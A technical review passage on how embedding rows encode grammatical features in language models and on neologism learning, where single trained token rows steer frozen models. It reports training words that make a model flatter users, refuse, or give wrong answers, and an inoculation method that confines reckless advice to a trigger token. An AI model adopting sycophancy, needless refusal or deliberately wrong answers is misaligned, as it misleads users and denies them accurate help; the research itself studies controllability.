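| Korean | object particle *eul* or *reul* | whether the noun ends in a consonant | EXAONE 4.0, 1.2 billion parameters |
| Turkish | *-de/-te* or *-da/-ta* ("in", "at") | whether the preceding vowel is front or back | Trendyol, 8 billion |
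| Italian | *un* or *uno* ("a") | the opening sounds of the next word | Minerva, 7 billion |
| French | *le/la* or *l'* ("the") | whether the next word begins with a vowel sound | Lucie, 7 billion |

Changing the amount of the relevant direction in the new word's embedding shifted the model's choice in every language. In Korean and Turkish, the particle or ending follows the noun, so the model doesn't have to predict the noun. In Italian and French, the article comes before the noun, and steering flipped up to 66% and 75% of choices, respectively. The Italian and French models have untied embeddings, which suggests the effect doesn't depend on tying.

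The French result is harder to interpret than the others. French has a space after *le* and *la* but not after *l'*, and the tokenizer has different tokens for words with and without a space in front. Kim and Lee's classifier compared tokens with a space, from after *le* and *la*, with tokens without one, from after *l'*, so it could have separated the two groups by spacing alone. The artificial words might then have taken *l'* because they resembled tokens without a space. The test also doesn't measure gender, because it groups *le* and *la* together.

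### Using a feature without reporting it

Kim and Lee then asked the English models whether an artificial noun began with a consonant sound, or in another version a vowel sound, and told them to answer yes or no. Changing the amount of *d* had weak and inconsistent effects on the answers, although the same changes had controlled the choice of article. Kim and Lee conclude that the feature a model uses when writing is not reliably available when it answers questions about sound.

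Another explanation is that *d* represents which article a word takes. In that case, we would not expect the model to use it to answer questions about pronunciation. The questions may also have been too hard for models of this size. Kim and Lee do not report how the models answered them for real words such as *apple*. If the models often got those wrong too, their failure on artificial words would be weak evidence about what *d* represents.

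Llama does seem to have other information about sound in its embeddings. McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, trained a classifier to predict the sounds in a word from its embedding in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. This gave them a direction for each common English sound. In the embedding of a real word, they subtracted the direction of its vowel and added that of another:

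$$e' = e + c\,(v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}})$$

Here *v* is a vowel's direction and *c* sets the size of the change. As *c* grew, the rhymes the model listed tended to switch to the new vowel. For *leet*, they changed from words with the vowel of *meet* to words with the vowel of *met*. So changing an embedding can affect a task that depends on sound, at least when the model only has to continue a list of rhymes.

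The gap between using and reporting also appears in grammar more broadly. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two sentences with its answers to questions such as which sentence was better English. Both methods were fairly accurate, but they agreed only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

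A model's answers about grammar also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model. A model may therefore answer grammar questions accurately without drawing on the information it uses to generate text. Asking a French model whether a new noun is feminine would be a poor substitute for testing whether it generates *verte* after that noun.

### What setting the feature by hand adds

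New French nouns moved along the gender direction, but other parts of the embedding matrix also changed, so the movement may not be what changed the model's choice of adjective. Kim and Lee's artificial words avoid this problem. Two versions of a word differ only in their amount of *d*, and the rest of the model is identical, so changing the amount of *d* is enough to change the article.

Setting a noun's component along the number direction by hand also shows how much is needed for agreement. In Studdiford and Misra's 2-billion-parameter model, singular nouns taught from pictures moved 0.164 along this direction on average, compared with 0.088 for those taught from text. These figures do not show whether the larger movement made agreement more reliable. Setting the component to each value while leaving the rest of the embedding unchanged would test this.

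A researcher could also combine the two methods by training a new noun's embedding, then resetting only its component along the number or gender direction to the starting value. If the new behaviour disappeared, that component must have been needed. If the behaviour remained, the rest of the embedding would be enough to produce it.

Kim and Lee's experiment leaves more doubt about real words. They removed *d* from the embeddings of real words only to train the second classifier, and did not test whether removing it would make a model write the wrong article before *apple*. The hidden layers might still recognise *apple* from the rest of its embedding and supply the right article. McLaughlin and colleagues' edits to real words suggest that the hidden layers use information about vowels from the embedding, but that result concerns a different feature. A simple test would be to reverse the sign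 of *d* in the embedding of *apple*.

### A proposed test for French gender

The same method could show whether a gender component in a noun's embedding controls agreement. The averaged French nouns are not suitable as they stand, because each has some gender left over from its two source nouns. A researcher would first have to remove it:

1. Train a classifier to separate known feminine and masculine nouns by their embeddings, and check it on nouns left out of the training.
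2. Remove its direction from the new noun's embedding, and repeat both steps until no classifier can predict gender from what remains.
3. Add back a chosen amount of gender, from a typical feminine value to a typical masculine one.
4. After each change, compare the model's scores for *verte* and *vert*, *fixée* and *fixé*, and *laquelle* and *lequel*.

This test is still a proposal. Sukumaran and colleagues, who suggested the removal step, also cite a warning that adjusting embeddings along a single gender direction may not remove a bias. Gender may need several rounds of removal, unlike the choice between *a* and *an*. If so, the researcher would have to test the removed directions both separately and together.

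The results would be evidence on whether the model represents gender as an abstract category. It would be using a shared gender feature if the same direction controlled adjectives, participles and relative pronouns, and separate mechanisms if each needed its own direction.

The point at which the model switches from masculine to feminine forms would also help explain the masculine bias. If the masculine default affects only adjectives and participles, the new word's embedding should have to be more strongly feminine for the model to choose their feminine forms than for it to choose *laquelle*.

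The same nouns could then go through few-shot learning. Removing a noun's gender would not make the task much harder, since the noun would probably still start close to the boundary. A harder task would be to set its gender to a typical masculine value and then teach the model that it is feminine.

Published experiments have tried parts of this. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) used the same repeated procedure to remove number from BERT's internal states. Removing it from the noun in the first eight layers made verb agreement worse, so BERT uses the information the classifiers had found. But removing directions learned from verbs had almost no effect on nouns, and removing directions learned from nouns had almost no effect on verbs. A French experiment should therefore learn the gender direction from nouns, because the difference between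 the adjectives *vert* and *verte* might not work for nouns.

Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, removed gender directions from the final-layer vectors of nearly 6,000 nouns each in French and Spanish. They wanted to reduce the difference between masculine and feminine object nouns while keeping the difference between pairs such as *acteur* and *actrice* ("actor", "actress"). The simplest direction, from the average feminine vector to the average masculine one, balanced these goals better than two kinds of classifier did. They measured only the vectors and did not test agreement. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* intervened on gender while a model translated between languages including French, but it changed features in the hidden states, not in the embedding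 of a new noun.

Editing the embedding of a known noun would give the most direct evidence of where gender is stored. A researcher could replace the gender component of *table* with a typical masculine value without changing the rest of its embedding. If the model then produced *vert*, it would be getting the gender of *table* from that component. If it still produced *verte*, either the rest of the embedding also encodes gender in a form that the classifier missed, or the hidden layers identify the word and supply its gender.

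## New words taught to large frozen models

Updating only the embeddings taught the French models a single property of a noun, and it can also teach a large chat model a new word for a whole way of answering, such as flattering the user or replying in one sentence. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) proposed this method, called neologism learning, in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They argue that models' concepts differ from people's, and that people need new words for both.

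The method adds a token to the vocabulary, freezes the model and trains only the new token's input row. Users can put the new word in ordinary sentences whenever they choose, whereas prompt tuning puts its vectors before every text. When the prompt doesn't contain the new word, the model's output is exactly the same as before, because no existing weight has changed and the researchers stop the model from generating the word. Lampinen and McClelland's method didn't guarantee this, because the new word's output row took probability from other words.

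In one of the first experiments, a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It strongly favoured 5 and 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. A new word trained to elicit varied answers raised that chance substantially, although the researchers had trained it on general questions rather than number guessing.

### How the new row learns

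Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly on a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters. They added "Give me a [new word] answer" to 700 questions. For each question they had answers that showed the desired behaviour and answers typical of the unchanged model, which gave 2,100 training examples. Training lowers this loss:

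$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_+ - r_-)\big) - \log \sigma\big(\beta\, r_+\big)$$

Here $r_+$ is how much training has raised the log-probability of the desired answer, and $r_-$ is the same for the ordinary answer. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly differences count. The first term rewards widening the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, and the second rewards raising the desired answer's log-probability.

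If β is 0.2 and training raises the desired answer's log-probability by 10 and the ordinary answer's by 4, the loss falls from 1.39 to 0.39. If training instead lowers the desired answer's by 10 and the ordinary answer's by 16, the desired answer still gains 6 relative to the ordinary one, but the loss rises to 2.39. Without the second term, the loss would be the same in both cases. In early experiments without it, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim found that both answers became less likely and the model's text became incoherent.

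The new word occurs only in the question, and the model never has to predict it. The gradient for its embedding row therefore comes entirely from the word's use as input.

Each new word's row started as a copy of an existing word's row. Hewitt and colleagues chose neutral words to copy, using *accurate* for three behaviours that concern length and *single* for four others. They noticed that training could make the rows unusually long, and in an additional experiment they added a penalty of 0.1 × max(‖*e*‖ − 1, 0), where ‖*e*‖ is the row's length, so that only rows longer than 1 were penalised. With training on varied wordings, the penalty raised the average score across many kinds of prompt from 86% to 89%, but lowered the score on prompts that asked for two behaviours at once from 76% to 54%.

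The length of a new word's embedding row matters more when the model can also generate the word and its input and output embeddings are tied, because doubling the row's length then doubles the word's score. *Token Distillation* reports that a Llama model with 3 billion parameters kept generating one new token whose row had grown very long.

### Seven behaviours

The table shows average results on 100 new questions. A Gemini model scored the last three behaviours from 1 to 10. The final column shows how far the new word moved the model from its usual behaviour towards the behaviour in the training answers.

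| Behaviour | Measure | Before | Training answers | With the new word | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | words | 778 | 1,512 | 1,046 | 36% |
| Short answers | words | 787 | 90 | 54 | 105% |
| One sentence | sentences | 42.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 98% |
| Using *like* | share of words | 0.3% | 9.0% | 9.3% | 103% |
| Flattery | score | 1.6 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 103% |
| Refusal | score | 1.3 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 95% |
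| Wrong answers | score | 1.3 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 103% |

The average was 92%. Training that only made the desired answers more likely, without comparing them with ordinary ones, reached 70%. It did especially poorly on *like* (30%) and long answers (4%).

For the last five behaviours in the table, ten examples in the prompt closed 46% of the gap on average, while the trained rows closed about 100%. Larger Gemini models closed 86% and 96% with the same kind of prompt, so the shortfall is partly because the small model learns little from examples in its prompt.

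Hewitt and colleagues also trained words for five narrower concepts, such as references to islands or forms of the verb *write*. For four of them, the new word worked about as well as describing the concept in English.

They then trained three new words together, one each for answers that were short, contained many numbers, or had a higher probability under a Gemini model. The last property is hard to describe in English. The new word for it produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for putting examples in the prompt.

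### The models' own descriptions

The training data never explained the new words, so Hewitt and colleagues asked the model what they meant. For the word trained on wrong answers, one reply described "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". Because such a description could be a guess, the researchers put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether it produced the same behaviour. They call this test plug-in evaluation.

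They tested synonyms and longer descriptions. To write each description, they asked 12 questions about the word and had a Gemini model condense the replies into one instruction. These instructions closed 83% of the gap on average, close to the 92% for the new words themselves. The most common synonym closed 25%, and the best synonym for each word closed 39%.

The 83% probably overstates how well the model could describe the words. Each question included the phrase "Give me a [new word] answer", so the replies displayed the behaviour as well as describing it. Replies about the *like* word were full of *like*, and the researchers suspect that Gemini picked up on this style.

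Many of the synonyms seem to come from the word each row started as. The row for using *like* began as *single*, and the model's synonyms for it were *solitary*, *lone*, *isolated*, *single* and *alone*. None of those tested closed more than 5% of the gap. The row for short answers began as *accurate*, and its synonyms included *exact* and *precise*. The rows appear to keep much of their starting meaning, while training adds something that changes the answers but barely affects the synonyms. Training the same behaviour from several starting words would test this.

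One odd synonym, *lack*, did work. The model suggested it for the new word trained to produce one-sentence answers, and asking for "a lack answer" cut the model's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4. Gemini never received the trained embedding row, so the word *lack* itself must shorten replies in both models. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because people would not expect them to have this effect.

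### Why the model must already be capable

Adding a new embedding row does not change how the frozen layers process their input. Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) note in *Skill Neologisms* that a new task must therefore be similar enough to what the model learned in pretraining that the model's weights already contain the circuits the task needs.

For the five narrower concepts, the model clearly met this condition. The same Gemma model wrote the training answers when given an English description of each concept, so the new word only had to replace that description.

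For long answers, the new word closed 36% of the gap and the English instruction based on it closed 39%. The model may have had trouble writing 1,500 words. The size of the single embedding row was probably not the obstacle, since the instruction did only slightly better.

A model can also be capable of something that it doesn't do when asked. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim told the smaller Gemma to "ensure" that its answers were 400 to 600 words long, or 600 to 1,000, and it never complied. When they replaced *ensure* with a trained word, it complied much more often, so the frozen model could already write answers of that length.

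Berthon and colleagues found that some ordinary words already work like this. They gave several models three examples of a logical operation on short strings of bits, followed by a new case. For XOR, which gives 1 when two bits differ, adding the operation's name improved accuracy substantially, more than an explanation did. For XNOR, which gives 1 when they match, neither the name nor an explanation helped. *XOR* is about 15 times as common as *XNOR* in recent text, so they suggest that *XNOR* received too little training to trigger a procedure. But since the explanation didn't help either, the models may be unable to carry out XNOR at all. If training a new embedding row for XNOR worked, it would show that the layers can carry it out.

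Zhong and Andreas's random transformers performed tasks that their layers had never learned, but Zhong and Andreas trained all the embeddings and output rows. Training a single row while thousands of others stay fixed can reorganise the input far less.

### One row against low-rank fine-tuning

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, compared neologisms with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a model cheaply. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix *W* in place and adds a product of two much smaller matrices to it:

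$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,UV^\top$$

The rank *r* is the number of columns in *U* and *V*, and α scales the change. LoRA changes how the layers process every text, unlike a new input row.

The researchers taught Mistral 7B to give answers of under 50 words and, separately, answers suited to young children. They compared LoRA with training a new embedding row, using the same 1,030 questions, answers and training settings for both methods. Each LoRA model had 3,407,872 trainable numbers, 832 times as many as the 4,096 in a new row.

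| Method | Words per answer | Gap closed | Child-friendliness (1–10) | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 303 | 0% | 3.0 | 0% |
| New word | 53 | 95.5% | 6.1 | 69.2% |
| LoRA | 346 | −16.5% | 5.7 | 60.3% |
| English instruction | 55 | 94.8% | 6.9 | 85.7% |

The LoRA model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the output limit, which makes its average answer length misleading. Its median answer length was 75.5 words, which closes 86.9% of the gap. Park and colleagues did not search for settings that suited LoRA, so the results don't show that a new row is generally better than fine-tuning.

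The English instruction did about as well as the new word on short answers and better on answers for children. Mistral could therefore already do both tasks, and neither required LoRA's main advantage, the ability to change how the model processes text. A more demanding comparison would use a task that the model fails with any prompt.

Training also took longer than the number of trainable weights suggests, because the gradient has to travel back through the whole model even when only one row is trainable. One pass over the short-answer data took 50 minutes for the new word and 80 minutes for LoRA.

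Using both words together worked less well than using either alone. Answers grew to 82 words, and their child-friendliness score dropped to 4.1. The researchers had trained the two words separately.

### A label whose effect lies in other weights

The experiments so far changed only the new row. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained a new token on a frozen model and then fine-tuned other weights, so the same row can be compared before and after fine-tuning.

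Their aim was to fine-tune a model on data that contains an unwanted trait, such as reckless advice about extreme sports, without making the model reckless in general. An existing technique, inoculation prompting, puts a prompt that asks for the trait before every bad example. The model learns to connect the trait with the prompt and shows it less when the prompt is absent. Africa and Holmes replaced the English prompt with a new token:

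1. They gave the token an input row and an output row, both copied from *thing*. With the model frozen, they trained these rows for 2,000 steps on questions about answers with and without the trait. A penalty discouraged rows longer than the median row in the vocabulary.
2. They froze the two rows and fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 5,000 examples. The token was the whole system prompt for the bad examples, and the rest were clean examples without it.
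3. They removed the token's rows before releasing the model to users.

Since the rows did not change in the second stage, any new effect of the token had to come from the LoRA weights. To measure this effect, the researchers compared the log-probabilities of a reckless and a safe answer to the same request. On the frozen models, an English prompt asking for the trait shifted the difference towards the reckless answer by 4 to 14. The trained token shifted it by only 0.6 to 1.6 on Qwen and not at all on Gemma. On OLMo, the token had about the same effect as any other one-word prompt.

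After fine-tuning, the same token raised the difference by 32 to 72. Part of this increase reversed a drop of 12 to 75 that fine-tuning had caused when the token was absent.

Africa and Holmes also compared the models' hidden states under the token with their states under about 1,040 ordinary prompts. They averaged the states over the middle third of the layers and defined the token's isolation as the distance from its state to the nearest ordinary one, divided by the typical distance between neighbouring ordinary states.

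| Model | Trained input row | Isolation on the frozen model | Isolation after fine-tuning | 95th percentile for ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | far from *thing* | 3.5 | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | far from *thing* | 0.8 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | close to *thing* | 1.3 | 22.4 | 2.1 |

The clearest evidence comes from OLMo, whose trained row stayed close to its starting word, with a cosine similarity of about 0.77, even though the token produced by far the most isolated state after fine-tuning. The ordinary word *thing* did not bring out the reckless advice. Across the models, Africa and Holmes found no link between how far a row was from the rest of the vocabulary and how isolated its state became. The separation was absent in the first layer they sampled and emerged between 15% and 40% of the way through the network. They conclude that the effect lies in the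 fine-tuned model's activations, not in the token's embedding.

Qwen fits this conclusion less well, because its token was already fairly isolated on the frozen model. The token's row also matters more than the conclusion suggests. A cosine similarity of 0.77 means an angle of about 40 degrees, so the row was still easy to tell apart from the row for *thing*. When the researchers skipped the first stage and used an exact copy of *thing*, the isolation on OLMo after fine-tuning was only 0.2. Fine-tuning seems to have amplified a difference already present in the trained row. The row identified the label, and the other weights determined its effect, much as the row for *table* in the earlier toy network identified the noun while a hidden unit made it feminine.

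The models' descriptions of the token, which worked as a label on both, fit this account. The frozen Qwen's 90 one-word answers about the token's meaning included *risky* four times and *careless* three times, though *imbalance* was the most common. OLMo mostly answered with words such as *entity* and *object*, which it also gave for the untrained copy of *thing*.

### Compared with the gender of a noun

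The gender of a new French noun has only two possible values and affects only the few words that agree with the noun. A new word for flattery changes hundreds of words in an answer, and the changes differ for each question. Flattery therefore seems to require far more information than gender, but most of that information could come from the layers that can already produce flattering text.

The amount of training also differs greatly. The French models were trained for one step on at most ten sentences, with the row starting halfway between the genders. The neologisms started from words unrelated to the behaviour and were trained on 2,100 examples. *Concept Tokens* (2026) similarly trains a single row on written definitions of a concept, making 200 passes over them. Because the starting points are so different, the extra training doesn't show how much more a row has to store for a behaviour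 than for a gender.

The third difference is how the row learns. In Conditions A and B, the French result probably depended on weight tying. Hewitt and colleagues trained an input row that the model never uses for output, so the row could learn only from the words after it, as in Conditions C and D. Because neologisms still worked, their result supports the prediction that an untied model could learn a noun's gender from an adjective, though nobody has tested this on French nouns.

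### Holding the content or selecting it

A single input vector, the size of one embedding row, can hold a long text. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained one vector for each text until a frozen model could reproduce the text from it. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced passages of up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99% accuracy. For random words, the limit was 792 tokens. The frozen layers could not have predicted the order of random words, so the vector must have held it. Ordinary text is partly predictable, so the same vector can encode a longer passage.

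Neologisms need much less information. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token carries at most 17 bits. The instruction "Be as concise as possible", which Hewitt and colleagues used to generate their short answers, is about six tokens long, so it carries at most about 100 bits. An embedding row that has the same effect doesn't have to contain more than that, because the rest of the information needed to write short answers is already in the frozen model.

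*Token Distillation* shows a similar division for the meanings of words. Many models split *palatable* into *pal*, *at* and *able*, whose rows contain little information about the whole word, so the layers have to build its meaning. The method trains one new row for the word until the later hidden states match those that the pieces produce. In its best version, the frozen models then defined 83% of new biomedical words correctly, compared with 19% when the new row was the average of the pieces' rows and 96% with the original pieces. With the new row, the layers no longer had to combine the pieces, but they probably still supplied the knowledge in the definitions.

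Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as a Markov Matrix*, formalize this idea of reuse by treating a new token's row as a weighted combination of a few existing rows. They prove that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of rows combined. The averaged French nouns started as combinations of two rows. However, the proof assumes that a few rows are enough. Almost any vector is a combination of existing rows if it can use enough of them, because a vocabulary usually has many more rows than each row has numbers.

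A pilot study by Africa and Holmes gives another reason to doubt that a row trained on a behaviour contains the whole concept. They trained each new word only on requests of the form "Give me a [new word] answer", then tested whether the model could recognise the concept in a text and compare two texts by it. The model failed in 11 of 12 cases. Training on direct questions about the word nearly always succeeded.

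Neologisms that stand for behaviours are therefore better described as selecting those behaviours. The frozen layers can already produce flattering or brief text, and the row makes them do so. Rounding the numbers in a trained row more and more coarsely would test this directly. If the row only selects a behaviour, it should still work at much coarser rounding than a vector that holds 792 random tokens.

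The two descriptions overlap for a new noun's gender. The frozen layers were not trained on the noun, so they can't store the fact that it is feminine, and its embedding row has to supply that one bit. The bit then selects between two agreement patterns that the layers can already produce.
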